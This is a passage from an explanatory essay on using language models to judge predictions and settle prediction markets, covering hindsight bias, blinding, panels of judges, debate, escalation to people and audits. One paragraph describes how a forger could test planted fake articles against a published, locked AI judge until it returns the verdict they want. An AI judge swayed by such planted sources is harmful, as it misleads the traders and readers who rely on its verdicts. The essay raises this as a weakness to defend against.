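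| Not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted version, after seeing the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. Most of the instructions reduced the average preference for particular groups, but they also changed individual answers in other ways, for example by making Qwen more likely to say "yes" to everyone. Showing the models a redacted version of the case didn't help much if the full version was still earlier in the conversation.

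This can be true even though Jhang's models seemed to follow a similar instruction well. Jhang averaged the upward and downward changes, which can cancel out. If an instruction raised half the estimates by 20 points and lowered the rest by 20, the average change would be zero, even though every estimate would be wrong by 20 points. Christian and Mazor measured the size of each change regardless of direction. They also used older models, and ignoring a person's race may differ from ignoring an outcome.

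Instructions to ignore the outcome are likely to be unreliable, because a model that has the outcome in its input has to estimate how much it changed the answer and then undo the change. The model can't observe what it would otherwise have answered, so it may correct too little or too much. Leaving the outcome out of the input avoids this problem, and a person can check that it was left out by reading the input.

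### Withholding the outcome

A model can send a question to a fresh copy of itself that hasn't seen the earlier conversation, which Christian and Mazor call self-blinding. People can't consult a version of themselves that never learned the outcome. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for self-blinding, and the models mostly accepted their blind copies' answers.

But the models didn't blind themselves very reliably. GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in only 35% when told to answer as if it didn't know them. It never stated the person's race or gender in its messages to the copy, but it often revealed the gender through pronouns. A resolver would do better to have ordinary software control what each copy sees.

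For the Hacker News project, this could mean splitting the work among three copies of the model:

1. The first sees only the original discussion and its date. It lists the predictions, fixes a reading of each, and estimates how likely each one was to come true.
2. The second researches what happened and gives a verdict on each reading, without changing it.
3. The third sees the discussion but not the verdicts, and grades the reasoning.

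If each copy used about as much text as Karpathy's single call, the whole job would cost under $200.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of medical AI, divides the work in a similar way. One reviewing step sees the evidence that arrived after a decision and checks whether the model invented facts or relied on later information, but it doesn't score the quality of the care. The step counts only explicit reliance on later evidence, so the true amount could be higher. Checking a resolver's written reasons would have the same limitation, because a judge can let the outcome influence a grade without mentioning it.

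Asking the first copy for a probability is also more useful than asking for a difficulty rating from 1 to 5, because probabilities let us calculate how unusual a pundit's record is. If the first copy gave each of a pundit's ten predictions a 20% chance, we would expect about two to come true. Five correct predictions would be impressive, since five or more would come true only about 3% of the time if the probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent.

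The main weakness of blinding is that it can't remove what the model learned in training. One discussion Karpathy highlights was about Theranos, a blood-testing company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal. Even if the prompt leaves out the collapse, a current model has learned about it and would struggle to estimate how likely it seemed in December 2015.

For recent predictions, a resolver could use an older model whose training ended before the outcome. A model trained in 2024 could estimate how likely a prediction for 2026 seemed, though it might be worse at the task than a newer one. This won't work for Heinlein's remarks from 1949. Graders could instead look for other people's predictions from the time, or betting odds and opinion polls from before the event.

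Documents from before the event are also safer because journalists who write after it have hindsight too. For *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators searched 50 news articles for passages that could trigger various biases in readers. In 11 of the articles, they found passages that could make an outcome seem more predictable than it was. The sample came from a collection built for research on persuasion, so the share in ordinary news may be lower. Still, a judge that rates difficulty from later articles could be influenced by a reporter's hindsight bias as well as its own.

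Researchers could adapt Fischhoff's design to test whether a model should interpret a prediction before seeing the outcome. They would choose vague predictions about events after the model's training cutoff, then give one copy of the model a report of what happened, another an invented report of the opposite, and a third no report. They would ask each copy what the author had meant and how likely the prediction had seemed. If the first two copies often interpreted a prediction differently, each in the way that made it fit the report it was given, then letting a resolver see the outcome first would inflate the author's record.

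## Disagreement between judges and the use of panels

A resolver can ask several judges for a verdict and go with the majority. This corrects many errors when the judges make different mistakes, but when they make the same ones, the panel costs more than a single judge and is hardly more accurate. In the most detailed test on prediction-market questions, a vote among three models was only one percentage point more accurate than the best of the three. The models' disagreements were more useful, because a split vote marked questions that the panel was likely to get wrong.

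Disagreement between two runs of the same model shows how much chance affects its verdicts. Disagreement between different models can also come from differences in their training. When a model disagrees with a person, either may be wrong, or they may have interpreted the prediction differently.

### Asking the same model again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated every comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the model's most common choice. The rate was much lower for most questions, but it reached 56% for one model on one question, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie. The test was deliberately hard, since the two answers were about equally good. Some of the changes came from showing the answers in a different order, which wouldn't affect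 a resolver that judges one prediction at a time.

Part of the randomness comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Yagubyan found that temperature 0 reduced changes in verdict but did not eliminate them. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that 2–9% of leading models' verdicts change when the judgment is simply repeated. The two identical FutureSearch agents fall within that range, since they differed on about 5% of questions.

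Repeating a question and taking the majority answer makes the verdict more stable. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs on average for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs. But the majority only shows the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model answers "no" in 80% of its runs, a single run is right 20% of the time, while a majority of 11 runs is right only about 1% of the time.

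### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree, even if neither has looked at the evidence. Suppose they resolve 100 predictions as follows.

| | Second judge: yes | Second judge: no |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: yes | 2 | 8 |
| First judge: no | 8 | 82 |

They agree on 84 of the 100, which sounds good. But of the 18 predictions that at least one of them marked as true, they agreed on only 2. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

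κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two judges agree on 84% of the predictions, and each answers "yes" 10% of the time. By chance, both would answer "yes" to 1% of the predictions (0.1 × 0.1) and "no" to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each judge had answered "yes" half the time, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

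Yagubyan's two models agreed on 76% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Kappa is about 0.89 for the two identical FutureSearch agents, assuming each answered "yes" as often as the whole system did. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups of judges and use the same scale.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers provide the closest human benchmark. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) had three fact-checkers research 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking, and rate each as true, misleading, false or impossible to tell. All three gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles, and at least two agreed on over 90%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38. On a finer scale of accuracy, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.56 for political articles and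 0.69 for the others.

Other studies report much higher agreement, partly because they count agreement differently. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of two American fact-checking sites, Snopes and PolitiFact, on 749 matching claims. The sites gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them. Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction among the other 228. They attributed 98 of the differences to Snopes' more detailed rating scale, 57 to claims that weren't quite the same, and 13 to one site having checked the claim before the evidence was available.

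They attributed another 59 to "differences in focus", and some of these look like differences between charitable and literal readings. For example, the sites agreed that members of Congress hadn't voted themselves a 21% pay rise, but Snopes called the claim false while PolitiFact called it "mostly false" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. The one contradiction was also about meaning, with the sites disagreeing about whether the politician Ben Carson meant only immigrants or Americans in general when he wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship.

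Fact-checkers also agree less about how false a statement is than about whether it is false. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's ratings of Donald Trump's statements with the Washington Post's. The two nearly always agreed that a statement was false, but their ratings of how false it was correlated at only 0.45. When PolitiFact rated statements "half true", the Post's ratings of them were seemingly random. The near-perfect agreement on falsehood is less impressive than it sounds, because the Post's database listed only false or misleading statements, which left the study little chance of finding any that the Post considered true.

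A vague prediction that partly came true is more like a half-truth than a falsehood. If professionals can't grade half-truths consistently, a model that disagrees with one of them about such a prediction isn't necessarily wrong.

### When a model disagrees with experts

For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked fact-checking experts whether factual claims in AI-written answers about the news were true. The experts were to mark a claim as false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Their agreement was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 on about 300 test claims. Wilde and colleagues concluded from the experts' written reasons that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably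 differ on how much evidence "most" requires.

The team also built an AI judge that could search the web. It matched the experts' final labels on 74% of the claims. A program that always answered "true" would have matched about 80%, but it would have missed every false claim. The judge's main error was rejecting claims that the experts had accepted.

Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of cases, they found that the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. The judge took the wording literally and marked the claim false, while the experts accepted it. A model that reads old predictions literally would disagree with lenient graders in the same way, so counting every disagreement as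 an error would understate the model's accuracy.

### Three models and 1,189 questions

Kota tested whether a panel of models resolves questions more accurately than one model. He used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, of which 59% had resolved "no", and gave every model the same documents for each question. The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano when describing the experiment but GPT-4o in the results tables, so it is unclear which one produced the results.

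Each model answered "yes" or "no", gave a confidence from 0 to 1 and explained its reasoning. Kota combined the answers by simple majority and by a confidence-weighted vote, which gives more weight to answers with higher stated confidence. In a separate test, each model received the others' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
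| Always "no" | 58.96% | 701 |
| Llama | 81.24% | 966 |
| OpenAI model | 82.34% | 979 |
| DeepSeek | 82.42% | 980 |
| Majority vote | 82.93% | 986 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% | 992 |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% | 905 |

The confidence-weighted vote answered 12 more questions correctly than DeepSeek. Kota calls this improvement statistically significant but reports no test. His other figures imply that the vote and DeepSeek disagreed on between 36 and 52 questions. With that many disagreements, a lead of 12 gives a p-value between about 0.07 and 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The questions also came from only 703 separate markets, so the real uncertainty is even greater.

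### Why the vote gained so little

Independent judges would have gained much more. If each of three judges is right with probability *p* and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.82, this is 0.551 + 0.363, or about 91%, so a panel of independent judges would have been nine percentage points more accurate than a single judge. All three judges would have been wrong on 0.18³ of the questions, or about 7 of the 1,189, whereas Kota's models were all wrong on 114.

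Kota measured the overlap in errors by marking each model's answer to each question as right or wrong and calculating the correlation for each pair of models. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean two models got exactly the same questions wrong. The correlation was 0.53 between the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 between the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 between DeepSeek and Llama. Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong.

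A majority vote among three models can correct one model's error only if the other two are right. The three models split on 211 questions. The majority was right on 122 of these and wrong on the other 89, where it overruled the one model that was right.

Some of the models' errors overlapped because they all read documents from the same search. When that search missed the relevant page, as it did for Glen Powell, no model could find the answer. A panel whose members searched separately might share fewer errors.

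All three models got the question about Medicaid cuts wrong because they applied the same strict reading of the criterion. They rated the cuts as likely to exceed the $800 billion threshold but answered "no" because no document explicitly confirmed that a bill had become law.

Kota's instructions may have encouraged this caution, which he treats as a bias that the models share. The same prompt instructed every model to decide on "definitive evidence" and to use its best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous, but none of them seems to have treated the evidence as ambiguous. Giving one panel member a differently worded prompt would show how much of the overlap comes from the instructions.

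*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between language models and another kind of AI judge. The possible causes it lists include shared training, unstated conventions, and every judge reading literally, but its data can't separate them.

### Choosing judges that err differently

Kota's models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but they still make many of them together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91–93% of the time, yet the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. To express what such a panel is worth, Hossain and colleagues convert it into a number of independent judges:

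effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average error correlation)

For these three models, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Kota's panel, with an average correlation of 0.60, also comes to about 1.4. The formula describes how much statistical information a panel provides but doesn't predict how accurate its vote will be.

Picking a panel's models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer. It also found more overlap between accurate models, so panels may gain less from voting as their members improve.

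The errors of small open-weight models were almost uncorrelated with those of leading models (0.07). When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best. Adding weaker judges therefore seems most useful when the strong ones often fail.

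### Debate

In Kota's debate, each model first answered alone. It then saw the other two models' answers and reasoning, without their names, and gave a final answer. The majority final answer was correct on 76.11% of questions, about seven percentage points lower than the vote without debate.

The models revised too few answers for persuasion to explain the panel's full drop in accuracy. Kota argues that confident models with wrong answers persuaded models with right ones, but the models revised only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, while the panel's verdicts got worse on a net 81 questions. Even if each of the 45 harmful revisions had made a verdict wrong and none of the others had corrected one, accuracy would have fallen by less than four points.

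Subtracting the revisions from the final scores shows how accurate the models were before they saw each other's answers.

| Model | In the vote without debate | In the debate, before seeing others | After seeing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 82.3% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek | 82.4% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama | 81.2% | 76.2% | 76.4% |

Nearly all of the drop occurred in the first round. All three models agreed from the start on 1,002 questions and were wrong on 198 of them. In the vote without debate, they were unanimous and wrong on only 114. The 84 extra errors roughly match the panel's overall drop. Persuasion can't explain them, because the models agreed on the wrong answers before seeing any arguments.

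A difference in the prompts could explain it. Kota describes the first round as identical to the process in the other test, but the prompts in his appendix differ. The debate prompt told the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided", which may have discouraged them from drawing inferences or using what they already knew. It also asked for more detailed reasoning. Nobody has run both tests with the same first prompt to see whether these differences matter, so Kota's result is weak evidence that debate makes resolvers less accurate.

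Persuasion may still have done some harm. The OpenAI model changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and 16 wrong answers to right ones, although a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Across all three models, the changes were split almost evenly between the two directions. This fits *Debate or Vote* (2025), which uses a mathematical model to argue that debate doesn't change the expected share of correct answers and that most of the benefit comes from voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a competing theorem, under which debate can beat voting if at least one early answer closely matches the truth.

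Both could be right about different tasks. Kota cites an experiment in which debate raised accuracy at arithmetic from about 70% to 95%, and points out that a model can check another's arithmetic step by step. If one resolver had found the CDC's measles count and another had not, the second could check the first's evidence in much the same way. Kota's models all had the same documents, so they could only argue about what the documents meant. Debate would not make a dispute over the meaning of "soon" any easier to settle.

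### Disagreement as a reason to ask a person

A split vote was a good sign that the majority might be wrong. Without debate, the majority was right on 88.34% of the 978 questions on which all three models agreed, but on only 57.82% of the 211 on which they split. Allen and colleagues found a similar pattern with people. They had groups of 26 members of the public rate the same articles as the professionals, based on the headlines and opening sentences. The groups' ratings identified true articles with 82.6% accuracy when the professionals had been unanimous and 74.2% when they hadn't.

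Kota therefore proposes escalation, or passing doubtful cases to a human judge. He also splits the questions by the models' average stated confidence, at the median of 0.91.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 97.87% of 563 correct | 75.42% of 415 correct |
| Split | 56.52% of 46 correct | 58.18% of 165 correct |

Confidence was informative only when the models agreed. A platform could accept the unanimous, confident verdicts, which cover 47% of the questions, and have people resolve the rest. The next table compares this with two rules that require less human time. The hours are based on 13 minutes per question, the average for FutureSearch's expert.

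| Questions sent to a person | Number | Hours of work | Wrong verdicts among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 203 |
| Split votes | 211 | 46 | 114 |
| Split votes and unanimous votes with low confidence | 626 | 136 | 12 |

Sending only the split votes to a person would leave more than half of the errors uncorrected. The strictest rule catches 94% of the errors, but people would have to resolve more than half of the questions.

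The 97.87% may be somewhat too high, because Kota set the confidence threshold on the same questions that he used to measure accuracy. The effect is probably small, since he used the median and didn't search for the best cutoff. A bigger concern is that a threshold of 0.91 may be of little use for other models, some of which might state a confidence of 0.95 for almost everything. A platform would need to set the threshold on one group of resolved questions and check it on another, and repeat this whenever it changed models.

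Agreement between the models was also a less reliable sign of a correct verdict in some subjects than in others. The models split on about 19% of the cryptocurrency questions, but the majority was wrong on 37%, so at least about half of those wrong verdicts must have been unanimous. On sports questions, the models split on 13% and the majority was wrong on fewer than 9%.

Unanimous verdicts could be misleading more often when predictions are vague. For example, Kurzweil predicted that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry by 2009. If three models all counted only built-in computers, they would confidently agree on "no", and the system would never pass the case to a person, even though the prediction is true under other admissible readings. A panel could expose this ambiguity by instructing one model to read the prediction literally and another to read it charitably.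 If their verdicts differed, and each model gave the same verdict when asked again, the wording would probably be the cause. The human judge could then report both verdicts instead of spending 13 minutes looking for more evidence.

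## Setting rules in advance, auditing verdicts and correcting scores

Even a good judge makes mistakes, so anyone who relies on its verdicts needs a way to limit their effect. A prediction market can commit to a judge and its instructions before trading starts. This stops people from changing the rules to suit their bets, but it also makes the judge's mistakes hard to undo. When someone grades a pundit's old remarks, no payout depends on the verdicts, so they can have people check some of them and then correct the overall score.

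### A judge locked into the contract

The political economist Andrew Hall wants to specify the judge in the contract. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* sets out his plan, which ForkLog's *Expert* (2026) dates to 22 January 2026. The publisher is part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in blockchain companies, and Hall also advises such companies.

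Whoever creates a contract would choose the resolution criteria, an exact version of a language model, its prompt and the sources it may consult. A cryptographic record on a blockchain would prevent later changes to these choices, and traders could read them all before they bet. After the event, the model would run with that prompt and its answer would decide who gets paid.

This would remove two causes of the disputes on Polymarket. Nobody could issue a clarification after trading had begun, which one trader complained had happened in the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale. The judge would also have no money on the outcome, unlike many of UMA's voters. Hall expects models to be accurate enough for many markets but gives no figures.

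Locking the judge doesn't fix a badly chosen source. One of Hall's own examples is a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, which relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't show the change until the 13th, so traders who had picked the right day lost. A locked model instructed to use that website would have given the same verdict.

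Clearer rules would prevent some disputes, and a language model can help find the unclear ones. Hall's team had GPT-4.1 grade the rules of 10,000 contracts for ten kinds of flaw in Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*. A statistical model based on those grades could tell a contract that traders later disputed from one that they didn't about three times in four. The flaws that best predicted a dispute were a vague core question, doubt about which person or organization counted, and the lack of a named source. Some of the disputes may have been in GPT-4.1's training data, so the team plans to repeat the test on contracts that haven't resolved yet. Astral Codex Ten likes the idea of having models write the rules, since they can easily list pages of special cases, but expects trouble the first time a model makes something up.

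### Planted articles and retired models

Hall concedes that someone could plant false stories in the sources that a contract names, and he recommends using several independent ones. But publishing the model and prompt also helps a forger, who can test fake articles on an identical judge until one produces the desired verdict. Measuring instruments are vulnerable too. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes a market on the temperature in Paris that relied on a single airport sensor. In April 2026 the sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and one trader won more than $21,000. The authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor.

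The provider may also withdraw the model before the contract ends. FutureSearch's resolver ran on Gemini 3 Pro in January 2026, and Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* gave 9 March as the model's shutdown date. Since then, nobody has been able to rerun those verdicts with the same judge through Google's service. If a contract had named Google's "latest" label instead of a version, its judge would have changed to a different model on 6 March without anyone editing the contract.

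Anthropic gives longer notice, but not enough for a contract that runs for years. In *Model deprecations*, it promises at least 60 days' notice and lists 22 January 2027 as the retirement date of Opus 4.5, FutureSearch's tiebreaker. It rules out retiring its newest models only until November 2027, and calls even that date tentative. A current Claude model would therefore not be a safe choice for a contract about 2028. An open-weight model would avoid the problem, because anyone can keep a copy.

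Even a model that is still available may give a different verdict when rerun. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* warns that a losing trader could rerun the same prompt and get the opposite answer, because small differences in the order of a chip's calculations can change the output. It describes a system that, according to EigenAI, produced identical outputs in 10,000 test runs on identical chips with specially written software. A resolver that searches the web would also have to save the pages it read, since a later search may return different ones. Neither measure would correct a verdict that was wrong the first time.

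### Mistakes that everyone knows about

Hall argues that a judge doesn't have to be perfect as long as it is predictable, because traders can allow for its known habits. Doing so protects the traders but makes the price less useful to everyone else, because the market would predict the verdict instead of the event, as would a forecaster trained on a faulty resolver's verdicts. Hall complains that prices on today's markets already reflect a "murky mix" of the event's probability and guesses about the verdict.

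Gensyn, a company that is developing its own resolution system, would let token holders overturn the locked model's verdict, but only by a very large majority. It calculates that the best threshold equals the model's accuracy, so overturning a model that is right 95% of the time should take 95% of the votes. This would make it very hard for a cheat to overturn a correct verdict. But when the model is wrong, anyone with just over 5% of the votes could block the correction, which the largest holder of UMA's token could do alone.

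Gensyn's calculation also assumes that all the other voters are honest. Gensyn warns that a cheat who can predict the model's errors has an advantage, and recommends testing the model on resolved questions first. It offers no solution for ambiguous questions, such as whether Zelensky wore a suit. Neither Gensyn nor Hall reports a trial of a locked judge with real money at stake.

Someone grading old predictions can publish the model version, the prompt, the acceptable readings of each prediction and the credit for partial hits before the model grades anything. This would prevent the kind of adjustment Spicer made when he changed his prompt to bring its grades closer to Arb's. If a reader later finds a mistake, the grader can still reverse the verdict and record the change.

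### What wrong verdicts do to forecasters' scores

Suppose a resolver gets a share *e* of its verdicts wrong at random. If a forecast was 0.1 away from the true outcome, it is 0.9 away from the wrong one. More generally, a wrong verdict turns a gap of *m* into 1 − *m*, which raises the squared gap by (1 − *m*)² − *m*², or 1 − 2*m*. The expected rise in a forecaster's Brier score is therefore

*e*(1 − 2*m*)

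where *m* is now the forecaster's average gap, ignoring its sign. The table shows the effect when 5% of verdicts are wrong.

| Forecaster | Brier score, correct verdicts | Brier score, 5% wrong at random |
|---|---|---|
| Always off by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Always off by 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The better forecaster's score becomes five times as high, while the weaker forecaster's score hardly changes. The better forecaster still has the better score, but by a smaller margin, so it takes more questions to tell the two apart.

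Errors that lean towards one forecaster's views do more harm than random errors. Each wrong verdict shifts the comparison between two forecasters by twice the difference between their forecasts, in favor of whoever was closer to the wrong answer. These shifts add up when the errors lean one way, but much of their effect cancels out when the errors are random, because some help one forecaster and some help the other.

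In the FutureSearch study, Bosse and colleagues had several models forecast their 1,499 questions. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a Brier score of 0.134, ahead of GPT-5 with 0.149, but it also powered the agents that resolved the questions. If its forecast had been 30 points closer than GPT-5's to the wrong answer on every question the agents got wrong, 38 such errors, or 2.5% of the questions, would be enough to explain its entire lead.

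It is unlikely that all the errors leaned so strongly one way, but a smaller bias could easily go unnoticed. Bosse and colleagues checked their ranking by redrawing the questions at random 10,000 times, and Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on a few lucky questions, but this check can't detect biased verdicts because every redraw uses the same verdicts.

### Correcting the share of true predictions

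If people have checked some of a judge's verdicts, they can estimate how often it errs and correct its totals. The method needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of true predictions that the judge marks as true, and specificity is the share of false predictions that it marks as false. Then

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where the observed share is the proportion of all predictions that the judge marked as true. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models.

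Suppose a judge marks 30% of 1,000 predictions as true, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected share is 0.27 / 0.87, or 31%. As a check, if 310 of the predictions were true, the judge would correctly mark 279 of them as true and wrongly mark about 21 of the 690 false ones as true, for a total of 300, or 30%.

The correction is small here because the false alarms offset most of the misses. The same judge would score a pundit who was right 80% of the time at only about 73%, and would score one who was right less than 23% of the time too high. Uncorrected verdicts therefore make good and bad forecasters look more alike than they are.

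The two error rates are also uncertain. Suppose they came from 100 predictions checked by people, in which the judge correctly labeled 28 of 31 true ones and 67 of 69 false ones. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% interval of about 25% to 38% for the share of true predictions. Using only the judge's 1,000 raw verdicts would give 27% to 33%, which is too narrow because it ignores the judge's errors. Using only the 100 human verdicts would give 23% to 41%, so the model adds only a little precision in this example.

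A model's verdicts, even after correction, sometimes add no precision to human verdicts. When Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges of which chatbot gave the better answer, human verdicts alone were more precise than any model's corrected verdicts. On an easier set of comparisons, one model was accurate enough to add precision.

A weak judge makes the correction unstable, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If both are 0.55, the divisor is 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share. The formula also can't recover the true share if the judge marks nothing as true. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines models that check the work of AI transaction agents, concludes that a reported rate of zero gives no information about the true rate without independent human data.

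### Why the correction can fail for vague claims

The formula assumes that every prediction is either true or false, and Lee and colleagues assume that human judges agree or have a rule for settling their differences. For predictions like "AI will soon transform mathematics", a language model's sensitivity as a judge depends on whose reading counts as correct, so a strict and a lenient auditor would produce different corrections from the same verdicts.

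The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often on the predictions people checked and on the rest. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 on precise predictions, but its specificity falls to 0.60 on vague ones because it is too lenient with them. If half of a pundit's vague predictions were true, the judge would mark 67.5% of them as true. Correcting that figure with the error rates for precise predictions gives 69%, which is even further from the true 50%.

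Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded a tie. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimated difference close to zero, with an interval more than 100 points wide.

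Fiedler had better results with a method that starts from the human verdicts and gives the model's verdicts less weight when the model is a poor judge. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Anyone comparing two pundits should therefore check a sample of each one's predictions, and separate vague predictions from precise ones if there are enough of both.

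Allowing partial hits requires even more checking, because with three grades instead of two, the auditor has to estimate six error rates, such as how often the judge calls a partial hit a miss. A corrected total doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so it can't be used to correct the grade of any single prediction.

### Designing an audit

An audit should include every case on which the models disagreed, because a random sample alone would miss most of the doubtful verdicts. It should also include a random sample, to catch errors that all the models made together.

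Suppose a panel resolves 1,000 predictions and disagrees on 150. People check all 150, plus 100 chosen at random from the other 850. They find 60 errors in the split cases and 4 in the random sample. At that 4% rate, the 850 would contain about 34 errors, so the panel got about 94 verdicts wrong in total, or 9.4%. Dividing the 64 errors found by the 250 checks would give 26%, which is far too high because the split cases are overrepresented. At 13 minutes each, the checks would take about 54 hours. After people corrected the 64 errors they found, about 30 would remain.

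FutureSearch has tried checking a random sample. Kota's data support checking split votes, but Kota only calculated the benefit from existing verdicts and didn't have people resolve the cases.

The human auditors should decide before they see the model's verdict. FutureSearch's agents were told to write arguments that would convince a skeptical reader, and such an argument could persuade an auditor even when it is wrong. This precaution rests on reasoning rather than evidence, because the published audits of resolvers don't compare auditors who saw the model's verdict with those who didn't. The auditors should read the model's evidence after recording their own verdicts, because some of the mistakes will be theirs, as the reviews for NewsBench showed.

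Publishing the reasons and sources for each verdict lets outsiders find remaining mistakes, as Arb's readers did. Nobody has measured how many errors such readers catch, and they probably check famous people's predictions most closely.

For vague predictions, both the model and the auditors should give one verdict on a strict reading and another on a lenient one. A pundit's record might be 31% true on the strict reading and 55% on the lenient one, with a margin of error of seven points on each. Readers could then see that the pundit's wording caused more of the uncertainty than the resolver's mistakes did. No published audit of a resolver seems to have used both readings, although the disputes over Kurzweil's record suggest it would matter.
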